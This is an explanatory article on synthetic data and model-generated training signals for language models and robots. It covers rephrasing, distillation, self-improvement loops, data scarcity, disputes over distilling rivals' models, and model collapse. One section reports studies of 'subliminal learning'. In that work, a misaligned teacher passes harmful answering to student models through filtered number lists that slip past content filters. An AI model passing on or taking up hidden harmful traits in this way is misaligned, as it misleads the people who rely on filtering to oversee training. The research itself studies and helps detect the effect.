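# Synthetic data and model-generated training signals for AI models and robots

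## What models can supply to the training of other models

Synthetic data is training data that a model or simulator produces, rather than data that people wrote or instruments recorded. According to *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), documents rewritten by a language model are now a standard part of the text on which developers train new models. Models also supply answers, grades, exercises and simulated environments, which are all called model-generated training signals. The model that produces the signal is the teacher, and the model that learns from it is the student. A single model can be both if it is trained on its own outputs.

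### How developers train a model

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic whose results depend on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, a program compares the network's output with a desired output and changes the weights slightly to reduce the difference.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage. A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in existing text, so nobody has to label anything. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, this stage uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Researchers track progress by the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. Fine-tuning continues the same procedure on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as radiology reports or polite answers to questions.

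Reinforcement learning trains a model without giving it a desired output. The model makes an attempt, something scores the attempt, and the training program makes the actions behind high scores more likely. The score, or reward, can come from people's preferences or from a mechanical check, such as whether a maths answer is right. The model learns a policy, a rule that maps what it observes to what it does next. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as something that acts, observes the effect and uses the feedback to adapt its policy. For a language model, the observation is the text so far and the action is the next token. For a robot, the observation is a camera image and the joint positions, and the action is a motor command.

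Many current robot policies are vision–language–action models. Developers start with a model pretrained on images and text, which already links the word "cup" to the look of cups. They then fine-tune it on demonstrations, which are recorded examples of a task with the actions taken. Usually a person steers the robot remotely (teleoperation) while a computer logs images, joint positions and motor commands many times a second. For each logged instant, the model receives the image and an instruction, and training adjusts its weights until its output is close to the person's command. Some developers then add reinforcement learning, with a reward for finishing the task. A well-known weakness of imitation alone is that a small error can move the arm into a position that no demonstration covers, and the model has not practiced recovering from there.

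### Four roles for a model's output

A teacher model can give a student model examples to imitate, target answers to questions, grades on its attempts, or the task itself and the environment in which to work on it. For example, the student might be learning to solve this school problem. A baker has 84 rolls, packs them six to a bag and sells nine bags. How many rolls remain?

A teacher model can supply a complete training example by writing both a question and its worked solution (9 × 6 = 54, then 84 − 54 = 30), which the student trains on as it would on a textbook page. The teacher can also rephrase existing text. *Synthetic Data Powering Pretraining* (Tramel, 2026), a lecture by a researcher at the chip company NVIDIA, shows a sentence about California's electricity supply and a model's rephrasing of it that keeps the same year, quantity and solar share.

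Suppose instead that a developer has thousands of such problems from schoolbooks but no solutions. The teacher supplies only the target answer, 30, with or without the working. It can also supply its probability for every possible next token, such as 90 per cent for "30" and 6 per cent for "54", which shows how likely the teacher is to make a particular mistake. Training a student to reproduce a teacher's outputs or probabilities is called distillation.

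When the training signal is a grade, the student model produces its own attempts, perhaps sixteen, and a verifier selects the ones good enough to learn from. A few lines of code can do this by comparing the last number in each attempt with 30. A second language model can also do it, and a judge of this kind is needed when the question is whether an explanation would help a ten-year-old. The code is an outside check because its result does not depend on the judgement of the model being trained. A grading model may share the student's misreading of "remain" and pass the wrong answer.

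Finally, a model can write new tasks, for example by changing the bag size to eight, adding a second customer or setting a price per bag. It can also write a program that generates endless variants and computes the answer to each. Such a program is a small environment, meaning anything that presents a situation, accepts an action and returns a result.

Models can fill the same roles in training a robot to put a cup on a shelf, though each role is harder to fill. A controller in a physics simulator can lift a simulated cup ten thousand times, and the logged images and commands serve as demonstrations that no person performed. To get target answers, a developer might use a phone video of somebody shelving a cup. The video contains no motor commands, so a model estimates the movement between each pair of frames, and the student trains on those estimates. When the robot attempts the task itself,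 a model that handles images and text can grade the final camera picture, while a pressure sensor in the shelf would provide an outside check. A language model can propose tasks ("put the blue cup behind the plate") and lay out simulated kitchens with shelves at different heights. A world model, which predicts what the camera will show after each movement, can replace the simulated kitchen.

The two cases differ in what determines the correct answer. The wording of the question is enough to establish that 30 rolls remain. Whether the cup slides off depends on friction, weight and grip, and a simulator has only the values that somebody gave it. According to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Robotics* (2026), simulation produces data with less effort but less fidelity, and its reliability depends on calibration against extensive real-world recordings.

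### Where the new information comes from

A student model that improves by training on synthetic data must be getting something it did not have before. That can come from a stronger teacher, a verifier, the physical world or extra computation, and many methods combine several of these sources.

A stronger teacher passes on what it learned from text or computation that the student never had, so the information is new to the student but not to the world. The teacher's level need not limit the student, which usually learns from other material as well. Roberts and colleagues trained a model with 22 billion parameters (weights) on a mixture with 32 per cent rewrites, all produced by a much smaller model that had nonetheless been trained with about ten times as much computation. The student predicted text better than its teacher on 10 of 16 sources, though its average across all 16 was slightly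 worse. It trailed the teacher most on code, which was plentiful in the teacher's training data but scarce in the student's human-written text.

A verifier selects among the student model's attempts. If one in sixteen attempts at a problem is right, the student can already produce the answer, and the verifier picks it out. A pass or fail result carries at most one bit of information on average, but it can be trustworthy. Physical trials provide measurements, such as whether a cup fell or stayed in place. Only these measurements can correct an error about friction that the teacher, the student and the simulator all share.

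Extra computation is the least intuitive of the four. It adds no new facts, but it can give the student conclusions that the data implied and the student had not drawn. Kim, Kotha and colleagues tested this in *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) by restricting models to 200 million tokens of web text. They trained a model with 300 million parameters, then used its outputs to train a fresh model of the same design, which had a lower loss than the first. They also averaged the predictions of eight separately trained models and distilled the average into a single model of the original size, which kept 83 per cent of the improvement from averaging.

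Roberts and colleagues found something similar with rewriting. They trained a rewriter on a fixed set of 5 billion tokens, had it rephrase that set, and trained a new model of the same size on a mixture of originals and rewrites. The new model beat the best run on the originals alone at all four sizes they tried, up to 3 billion parameters. Rewriting took considerable computation. By their estimate, a rewriter as large as the new model uses about two-thirds as much computation to produce a token as the new model uses to learn from it. All these gains are reductions in prediction loss, in models far smaller than commercial ones, so they show that computation alone can help, but not how far the benefit extends.

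### Single transfers and loops

In the experiments with fixed text, a teacher produces a signal, a student trains on it, and the process stops. In a self-improvement loop, the student becomes the next teacher. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term for a process that runs without continuing human annotation or correction and repeats, with each round's outputs providing a better signal for the next. The definition allows outside teachers and verifiers as long as the whole process is automatic.

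A training loop can improve a model once without continuing to improve it. For example, a model might solve 40 per cent of a thousand school problems on its first try and another 30 per cent at least once in sixteen tries. If a developer trains it on the correct solutions, its first-try rate climbs towards 70 per cent. The next round adds much less, because the model now reliably solves most of the problems within its reach, and the remaining 300 yield few or no correct attempts. Later gains shrink towards zero, so an experiment that stops after one round cannot show whether a loop will keep improving the model. To keep gaining over many rounds, a loop needs new material, such as problems just beyond the model's current reach or fresh measurements from the world.

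Yang and colleagues also rank ways of acquiring data by autonomy, from selecting existing documents, to interacting with tools and simulators, to generating data from the model alone. The ranking measures independence from existing data, not how much each method can add, because a model that generates its data with no environment and no outside check has no source of new information except computation.

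### Why developers turned to synthetic data

The immediate reason was that demand for training text was outgrowing the supply. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that the computation spent on pretraining grows fourfold each year while the text on the web grows by 3 per cent. Under a widely used rule, training makes the most efficient use of computation at about 20 tokens per parameter, so a model with 70 billion parameters needs some 1.4 trillion tokens. Repeating the same text helps only up to a point, which Tramel puts at about four passes for conventional models and about two for the "mixture of experts" designs now common in the most advanced models, in which each token passes through only part of the network.

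*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, revised 2024) gives the estimate of how much text exists that most later work cites. It uses Google's index as a proxy for the searchable web, at about 250 billion pages, with some 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and four bytes per token. Combining these numbers, with the uncertainty in each, gives a median of 510 trillion tokens.

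| Stock (2024 revision) | Median, trillions of tokens | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages | 130 | 100–260 |
| Indexed web | 510 | 130–2,100 |
| Whole web, including closed platforms | 3,100 | 1,900–5,200 |
| Images, as text equivalent | 300 | none given |
| Video, as text equivalent | 1,350 | none given |

Much of this text is poor. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that 10 to 40 per cent of deduplicated web text is good enough to train on, and that training on it repeatedly could multiply its value by up to five. *Will we run out of data?*, a summary published by their research institute, Epoch AI, puts the resulting effective stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 per cent interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion. The largest known training sets at the time held 10 to 15 trillion tokens and had been growing about 2.4-fold a year. If that trend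 continued, a single training run would use the whole stock between 2026 and 2032, with a median estimate of 2028.

The 2022 version of the forecast had high-quality text running out by 2024. Epoch AI explains that it pushed the date back because of two findings: carefully filtered web pages train models at least as well as books and papers, and repeating the data a few times does little harm. No comparable recount has replaced the 2024 figures, and Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) still rely on them in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) is more pessimistic, estimating that available text covers only around 10 per cent of what the next generation of models would need. That estimate assumes a tenfold rise in demand, and it holds only if today's largest training runs already use all the available text, which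 is hard to reconcile with an effective stock of 300 trillion tokens. Opinion inside the industry is also divided. Tramel's lecture quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, as saying that "we have but one internet", and Oriol Vinyals of Google as claiming a year later that there were "no walls in sight".

Cost, like scarcity, favored synthetic data. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that ten million people typing all day would produce about 70 trillion words in a year, for hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. Tramel estimates that a small model running on 2026 chips can rephrase text for between $0.75 and $3.70 per billion tokens, about a tenth of the price on the previous generation of chips. Expert annotation costs even more than ordinary writing, and Yang and colleagues add that human feedback becomes less informative once a model matches the people who grade it. Synthetic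 data is one of several responses. Xu and colleagues, for example, got the equivalent of 1.3 times as much text by hiding random words from the model during part of its training.

Robotics never had a large stock of existing data to exhaust. Language models train on trillions of tokens, whereas the largest robot datasets hold, by the Stanford Emerging Technology Review's count, at most a million or so episodes, each a full record of what a robot saw and did during one task. The video in the table can't fill this gap by itself, because footage doesn't contain motor commands or contact forces, and human hands differ from robot grippers. This is true even though the video amounts to roughly 1.4 million years of footage at Epoch AI's rate of 30 tokens per second, and a good deal of it must show hands at work. Developers could collect the text that people had put on the web for their own purposes,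 but someone who puts a cup on a shelf leaves no record of what their fingers did. Robot developers must therefore either pay for each recording or use a model or simulator to produce the missing data.

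## Text written by one model to train another

### Rephrasing, conversion and generated textbooks

A developer who wants more pretraining text can have a model rewrite a web page as a clean article, convert it into questions and answers, or use it as the seed for a textbook. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) tried all three in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, using the same teacher, a 7-billion-parameter model from Mistral, and the same source, unfiltered pages from Common Crawl.

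To write an article, the model was given a page and told to rewrite its content in the style of Wikipedia. For questions and answers, it was told to write pairs that together covered everything on the page. For a textbook, the model first turned the page into an outline of ten chapters for a named audience, such as college students, and then wrote each chapter from the outline alone, with exercises at the end. A simple filter discarded outputs that were much too short or too long.

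One of their pages advertised an intercooler, a car part that cools compressed air before it enters the engine. The first three rows of the table are shortened versions of that page and the model's two rewrites, and the textbook row is invented.

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Web page | B&B intercooler, Porsche 911, 1978–1989. 100% more cooling area than stock. Cooler air to engine. |
| Article | The B&B intercooler is a cooling system for Porsche 911 cars built from 1978 to 1989. It has twice the cooling area of the original part, so the engine receives cooler air. |
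| Questions and answers | Which cars does the part fit? The Porsche 911, 1978 to 1989. Why is it larger? To send cooler air to the engine. |
| Textbook | Compressing air heats it, and hot air holds less oxygen per litre. An intercooler removes some of that heat. Exercise: why can an engine burn more fuel when its air is cooler? |

The article and the question–answer version contain only what was on the page, in a form that is easier to learn from. The textbook's physics, including any mistakes, comes from the teacher's weights. Both methods introduce errors. In the real question–answer version, one question asks for the cooling area of the original part, and the answer is that it has 100 per cent more than the original part. A sample textbook outline about a baseball team's spring training lists a league as one of the team's practice fields.

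### How much the rewritten text helps

Kang and colleagues trained about 600 models, with 100 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 200 billion tokens. Each model learned from web text alone, from one type of synthetic text alone, or from a mixture that was 33 or 67 per cent synthetic. The researchers then measured the loss on other text, including books, legal documents and scientific papers.

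Rephrased text alone was no better than web text. But at the larger data budgets, a mixture of one-third rephrased text and two-thirds web text reached the same loss as web text alone five to ten times faster. Raising the rephrased share to 67 per cent made little difference. The proportion mattered more with textbooks, which did notably worse than web text when used alone. A mixture with 67 per cent textbooks still did worse, while one with 33 per cent did better after about 20 billion tokens.

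The team trained about 400 further models to find the best share of model-written text in the training data. For articles, the best share was about 30 per cent at every scale they tried. For questions and answers, it fell from around 50 per cent in small runs towards 30 per cent in larger ones. For textbooks, it was often below 5 per cent in small runs and rose with scale.

Mixtures of synthetic and web text win partly because of coverage. Synthetic text uses a slightly narrower range of words, and a model does badly on tokens that were rare in its training data. In these tests, those tokens included blank lines and stray Danish words, which web text supplies. But coverage can't be the whole explanation, because web text alone had the word frequencies closest to the test text and still lost to the mixtures.

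The speed-up also depends on what the rewriting replaces. Unfiltered web pages have more room for improvement, so a developer who already filters carefully should expect a smaller speed-up. The predictions for budgets beyond 200 billion tokens are extrapolations from fitted curves, though those curves predicted the 200-billion-token runs to within about 0.4 per cent. The curves also suggest that a high share of synthetic data works less well for larger models.

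*Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining* (DatologyAI, 2025) reported similar speed-ups with models of up to 8 billion parameters. DatologyAI sells data curation, and the dataset it tested, BeyondWeb, is part of its product. The team mixed 40 per cent synthetic text with 60 per cent ordinary web text and averaged scores over 14 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 180 billion tokens scored 63.7 per cent with BeyondWeb and 56.6 per cent with web text alone. The BeyondWeb model matched the web-only score after 23.2 billion tokens, a speed-up of 7.7 times.

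That figure reflects both selection and rewriting, because the team rewrote pages it had first selected for quality. A fairer measure of the rewriting is the 2.7-times speed-up over a rephrased dataset from NVIDIA, which also started from selected pages. The choice of prompts also matters. In models with 1 billion parameters, simply converting text to questions and answers added 1.8 percentage points to the web-only score, while BeyondWeb's wider range of formats added 6.7.

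In the main comparisons of both studies, there was plenty of web text to mix in. When DatologyAI's team limited the supply, having a model continue existing pages helped little more than repeating them, whereas text written to fill gaps in the web data helped much more. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) focused on scarce data in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*. They fixed the human-written text at 200 million tokens, about 164,000 documents, and trained a model with 300 million parameters on it for as long as that helped. Adding up to 32 rephrasings of each document lowered the loss on ordinary web text from 3.55 to 3.41. They estimated that using 1.48 times as much real text would have achieved the same loss. More rephrasings would probably have added little.

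The researchers improved on this by joining all the rephrasings of a document end to end, with the original last, into one long "megadoc", which raised the equivalent to 1.64 times. They suspect that the order helps because reconstructing a detailed original from loose paraphrases is harder and more instructive than the reverse. In another version, the teacher wrote passages of reasoning that explained how each part of a document led to the next, and the researchers inserted these into the original, which raised the equivalent to 1.80 times.

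### Why a larger teacher adds little to rewriting

The teacher in the megadoc experiments had 8 billion parameters and was trained on far more than 200 million tokens, so the student may have gained some of the teacher's knowledge. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, especially for the inserted reasoning. But if the teacher's knowledge were the main reason the text helped, more knowledgeable teachers should produce better training text, and for rephrasing they mostly don't.

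Kang and colleagues compared teachers from the Llama 3 family with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. Text from the 8-billion-parameter teacher was better to train on than text from the smallest, but the largest gave no further gain, and its articles were consistently worse. DatologyAI's team found only marginal gains from using teachers with more than 3 billion parameters. The team also found that plain summaries of web pages could match Cosmopedia, a large public collection of model-written textbooks and stories, which suggests that much of the benefit of generated text comes from fitting more information into fewer words.

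In *Self-Improvement via Synthetic Data Augmentation*, Kotha, Schmidt and Hashimoto (2025) used one 8-billion-parameter model as both teacher and student. The model rephrased a small collection of documents many times and was then trained on the results. Its performance on questions about those documents improved by 16.6 per cent, compared with at most 3.5 per cent from training on the originals. Since the documents were the same, the gain must have come from the computation used to rephrase them.

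The method was much weaker when the questions did not come from the documents. Rephrasing an anatomy textbook improved answers to a standard anatomy test by only 3 per cent, while letting the model look up passages in the same book improved them by 12.6 per cent. Using a 70-billion-parameter teacher improved the result on the first set of questions by only 1.2 per cent, and using a teacher that had already trained on the documents gave no clear improvement. In a loop built on rephrasing, therefore, a student that becomes a better model does not become a much better rephraser.

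### Learning from the teacher's probabilities

In distillation the teacher's knowledge is the point. Suppose a text begins "The baker put the rolls in the" and, to keep the sums short, only three words can follow. The teacher gives each word w a probability p(w) and the student gives it q(w). The usual distillation loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree and grows as they separate:

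D(p‖q) = Σ p(w) × ln( p(w) / q(w) )

| Next word | Teacher, p | Student, q | p × ln(p/q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| bag | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.392 |
| oven | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.139 |
| box | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.069 |
| Sum | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.184 |

The loss is 0.184. Training reduces it by adjusting the student's internal score for each word in proportion to p − q, which is +0.3 for "bag", −0.2 for "oven" and −0.1 for "box". The student learns in one step that "bag" is likely and that "oven" is twice as likely as "box".

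Often the developer has only the teacher's text. The student then trains on each sampled word as if it had probability 1. When the sample is "bag", the push on "bag" is +0.6; when it is "oven" or "box", the push on "bag" is −0.4. Since "bag" turns up 70 per cent of the time, the average push is 0.7 × 0.6 − 0.3 × 0.4 = +0.3, the same as with the full probabilities. Text alone is therefore enough to train the student, though it needs more text because sampling adds noise. This is why a company can distil a rival's model that it can reach only through a chat service.

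Training on the teacher's text has the same weakness as imitation in robotics, because an early mistake can put the student in a situation the teacher's examples don't cover. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher scores each token by the log of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's. If the student writes "oven", to which the teacher gives a probability of 0.2 and the student 0.4, the score is ln(0.2/0.4), or about −0.69, and training makes that word less likely. If it writes "bag", the score is +0.56, and training makes that word more likely. The student gets feedback on every token it writes, including its mistakes, whereas checking the final answer gives one score for the whole attempt. The developer needs the teacher's probabilities, which are easy to get from its own model but usually impossible to get from a competitor's.

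### Distilled reasoning models

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes the best-known demonstration. R1 is a large model that learned to write out long chains of reasoning, mainly through reinforcement learning. The researchers collected about 800,000 of its outputs. Roughly three-quarters were solutions to reasoning problems, filtered to keep only acceptable ones. They then fine-tuned six existing open models on this text, without using reinforcement learning on those models. The table gives average scores for single attempts at the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students.

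| Model | Score, per cent |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 79.8 |
| Distilled, 32 billion parameters | 72.6 |
| Distilled, 7 billion parameters | 55.5 |
| Distilled, 1.5 billion parameters | 28.9 |
| 32 billion parameters, reinforcement learning without distillation | 47.0 |

The most informative comparison is in the last row, where a 32-billion-parameter model trained directly with reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps performed far worse than a model of the same size trained to copy R1's reasoning. However, a longer or better-tuned run might have narrowed the gap, and the second model was cheap to train only because someone had already paid to train R1.

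Alibaba's Qwen team compared the methods more directly in its *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). An 8-billion-parameter student trained on teachers' text scored 55 per cent on the same examination. Reinforcement learning then raised the score to 67.6 per cent, using 17,920 hours of chip time. On-policy distillation from the same starting point reached 74.4 per cent with 1,800 hours of chip time.

By 2026 developers were using the technique to combine the skills of several teachers in one student. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes how the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi trained its own specialist models with reinforcement learning, then had each one score a single student's attempts token by token in its field. Earlier work mostly used distillation to shrink a large model into a small one.

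### When a student exceeds its teacher

None of DeepSeek's six student models matched R1 on the exam. This is the normal result because the loss reaches zero when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's, so a student needs something besides perfect imitation to do better than its teacher.

A student model can sometimes average out its teacher's errors. If the teacher answers each question correctly 60 per cent of the time and spreads the other 40 per cent over many different wrong answers, a student that learns these probabilities and always gives its most probable answer will be right every time. The teacher could get the same result by answering each question many times and taking the most common answer, so the student saves computation but adds no knowledge. If the teacher gives the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, the student learns that mistake.

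Discarding the teacher's failed solutions also helps, because it gives the student better examples than the teacher produces on average, though the improvement then comes from whatever identified the failures.

Students surpass their teachers most when they have knowledge from another source, as the student in Roberts and colleagues' experiment had from human-written text. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI tested an extreme case in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) by fine-tuning GPT-4 on labels from a model at about the level of GPT-2, which was released four years earlier. On language tasks, GPT-4 performed close to the level of GPT-3.5 with a training method that let it disagree with its teacher when confident. That ability came from pretraining, and the weak labels indicated which task to perform. GPT-4 still did worse than it could with correct labels.

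### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student model can also pick up traits from its teacher that nobody intended to pass on. Cloud, Le and colleagues showed this in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). They instructed a small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 nano, to act as if it loved owls and had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. A filter removed every answer that contained anything except correctly formatted numbers. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of these lists and asked it for its favourite animal in fifty wordings. It named the owl in more than 60 per cent of its answers, against 12 per cent before training. Training on numbers from a teacher without the instruction had no comparable effect.

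The researchers repeated the experiment with a teacher that gave harmful answers to ordinary questions, a side effect of fine-tuning it on insecure code. This time they also removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. Students trained on the remaining numbers gave harmful answers to nearly 10 per cent of neutral questions. The original model gave none, and students of harmless teachers gave fewer than 1 per cent.

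The effect mostly disappeared when the teacher and the student came from different starting models, which is evidence against a hidden meaning in the numbers that any reader could pick up. Putting the lists in a model's prompt instead of training on them also failed to transmit the preference. Cloud and colleagues attribute the effect to shared starting weights. Making a model favour owls shifts many weights slightly, and those shifts also slightly alter which numbers it produces. A student with the same starting weights can match the altered numbers by making similar shifts, and the preference for owls comes with them. The researchers proved a version of this for a single, very small training step. They also showed it in an image classifier, where a student learned to recognise handwritten digits with more than 50 per cent accuracy by imitating its teacher's irrelevant outputs on random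 noise.

Later work suggests the effect is narrower than it first appeared. In *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (2025), Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues traced most of it to a small number of tokens at which teachers with different preferences would have written different things. Excluding those tokens from training largely removed the transfer, and paraphrasing the prompts usually suppressed it. The proof doesn't cover long training runs or text rewritten by another model. The practical risk is therefore greatest when a company distils one model into another with the same starting weights and relies on a content filter to catch unwanted traits. A student with unrelated starting weights should be much less likely to pick up traits this way, though it can still copy bad behaviour visible in the text.

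### Practice and disputes among developers

Leading developers publish little about their training data, but they clearly use synthetic text. DatologyAI's team cites reports from the makers of Kimi K2, Qwen 2.5, Grok and GPT-5 as evidence that they make substantial use of rephrasing or have gained from it. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), synthetic data is still not replacing real data in pretraining, which fits the finding that rephrased text works best when it makes up less than half of the training mixture. Distillation is also routine. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes it as a legitimate way for leading companies to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models.

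No developer has disclosed how much computation it uses to generate data. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computation for research and development in 2024, and that the final training runs of its released models accounted for 9.6 per cent of that. The share was 22.6 per cent at MiniMax and 12.3 per cent at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies. The remainder includes experiments, unreleased models and synthetic data, so it gives only a loose upper limit on spending on synthetic data. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* mentions "some guesses" that data generation uses around 20 per cent of computation, but does not say who made them.

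Even if that guess is right, simple rephrasing is unlikely to be the main expense. At the prices Tramel gave for small models, rephrasing ten trillion tokens would cost less than $40,000. The money more plausibly goes to having large models write long worked solutions, many of which the developer throws away.

Distillation has become contentious when companies train on a competitor's outputs without permission. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. It attributed over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax. For comparison, DeepSeek distilled R1 into its six student models with about 800,000 examples. Besides collecting answers to copy, the companies allegedly had Claude write out the reasoning behind finished responses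 and grade work against rubrics. The grades would provide rewards for reinforcement learning.

Anthropic based the attributions on internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, corroboration from other companies, but it did not publish the underlying records. It also has interests at stake, because it competes with all three companies and argued in the same post for restricting chip exports to China. In *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?*, Liu (2026) reported that CNN had asked the three companies for comment, but included no reply from any of them. Liu also noted that OpenAI had made a similar accusation against DeepSeek that month in a memo to a US congressional committee, and that DeepSeek had not commented publicly on the memo.

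Moonshot did answer a later accusation. In July 2026 it released Kimi K3, an open model that ranked close to the best American ones, and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said the company had distilled Anthropic's model Fable to build it. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* reported one piece of public evidence, an analysis in which Ryan Greenblatt of the research organisation Redwood Research found that K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of answers. Such evidence is suggestive but weak, because a model can pick up the name from AI-written text on the web, as Denain and Wu point out about similar behaviour in a Z.ai model.

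Moonshot's head of business, Huang Zhenxin, denied that K3's gains came from distillation and credited three in-house techniques, one of which he said made 20 trillion tokens of training data as effective as 40 trillion (UDN, *Kimi K3遭控蒸餾Claude 月之暗面：性能源自三大自研技術*). Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*, reported that other researchers objected to the lack of evidence for the American claims.

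The accusations have since widened. In an advisory of 8 September, US agencies accused six Chinese companies of extracting capabilities from American models. Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, reported on 30 September that OpenAI had accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that neither the advisory nor Anthropic's figures, which by then covered seven Chinese labs, measure how large a part distillation plays in China's AI sector. Counts of exchanges can't measure this, because they don't show how well the same models would have performed without those exchanges.

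## Model collapse

Model collapse is a loss of accuracy or variety across successive models when each one learns from the outputs of earlier ones. The 2023 preprint *The Curse of Recursion* made the idea widely known and led to a paper in *Nature*, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024), which distinguishes two stages. In early collapse, a model loses information about rare cases. In late collapse, its outputs bear little resemblance to the original data and often vary much less.

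Their main experiment fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia text. They gave the model each block of 64 tokens, had it write the next 64, and fine-tuned the next model on the results. By the fifth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers produced text about something translated into more than 100 languages. When the researchers kept a random 10 per cent of the original text in every round, performance fell only slightly. Part of the narrowing in the models' output probably came from beam search, which looks for a highly probable continuation instead of drawing one at random, and so leaves out unusual wording even before any retraining.

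### Three meanings of collapse

Researchers have since used the term in conflicting ways. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions in 28 papers, most of which describe one of three outcomes:

- The model loses rare cases, such as unusual names or minority dialects, even if its average performance barely changes.
- The model's error on real data grows, either by a limited amount or without end.
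- The scaling curve flattens, meaning that more training data stops reducing the error.

*A Tale of Tails* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) linked flattening scaling curves to the loss of rare cases. If a teacher model never writes about a rare topic, a student model can't learn it from the teacher's text, however much there is.

The choice of definition can reverse a conclusion. In one experiment that Schaeffer and colleagues describe, an image generator's error doubled over five rounds and then stopped rising. The researchers who ran it called this collapse because the error had increased, but others later cited the same graph as evidence against collapse because the error had levelled off. The error on real text also eventually levelled off in the *Nature* paper's language experiment. From their reading of the preprint, Schaeffer and colleagues put it at 12.5 to 50 per cent above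 the first model's error.

### Fitting a Gaussian repeatedly

The simplest example uses a Gaussian, or bell curve, which is fully described by its mean μ and its variance σ², the average squared distance from the mean. Suppose a developer draws n values from the true curve, fits a new curve to them, draws n values from the fit, discards the old values and repeats. Maximum likelihood, the standard fitting method, chooses the curve that makes the observed values most probable. For a Gaussian, that means using the sample's own mean and variance:

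m = (1/n) Σ xᵢ and s² = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − m)²

On average, s² is too small, because m comes from the same values and therefore lies closer to them than μ does. The exact relation is

Σ (xᵢ − m)² = Σ (xᵢ − μ)² − n(m − μ)²

The first term on the right averages nσ². The squared distance between m and μ averages σ²/n, so the second term averages σ². Subtracting gives (n − 1)σ², and dividing by n gives the expected variance of the fitted curve:

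E[s²] = σ² × (n − 1)/n

Each round multiplies the expected variance by (n − 1)/n, so after t rounds it is σ² × ((n − 1)/n)ᵗ. With n = 100, the expected variance after 100 rounds is about 37 per cent of σ².

The mean also drifts, because each fit moves it by a random amount. These movements add up to an expected squared error of σ² × (1 − ((n − 1)/n)ᵗ), which equals the variance that the curve has lost. The curve therefore tends towards a narrow spike, typically about one original standard deviation (σ) from the true mean.

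| Rounds | Variance left, n = 100 | Variance left, n = 1,000 | Typical error of the mean, n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99.9% | 0.10σ |
| 10 | 90% | 99% | 0.31σ |
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 0.80σ |
| 500 | 0.7% | 61% | 1.00σ |

Dividing by n − 1 instead of n when estimating the variance stops it from shrinking on average but doesn't prevent collapse. Shumailov and colleagues proved that the variance still goes to zero in almost every run. Each round multiplies the variance by a random factor, and a 50 per cent rise followed by a 50 per cent fall leaves it at 75 per cent of its original value. A few runs with enormous variance keep the average up. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues for defining collapse by what happens in a single run, since no developer can afford to train many sequences of large models and average the results.

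Rare cases disappear first. A word expected to appear once in a sample has a 37 per cent chance of being missing, compared with about one in 22,000 for a word expected to appear ten times. A model that copies the sample's frequencies then gives the missing word a probability of zero, so the word can't return. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that, with as much text as the web holds, this simple model would take trillions of rounds to collapse totally, leaving only one word. Even with that much text, rare words can vanish in the first round.

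### Replacing data or accumulating it

The Gaussian example discards all earlier data after each round. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues challenged this assumption, because new synthetic text is added to the existing web rather than replacing it. They found that the error grows without limit when each round replaces the data but stays bounded when the data accumulates.

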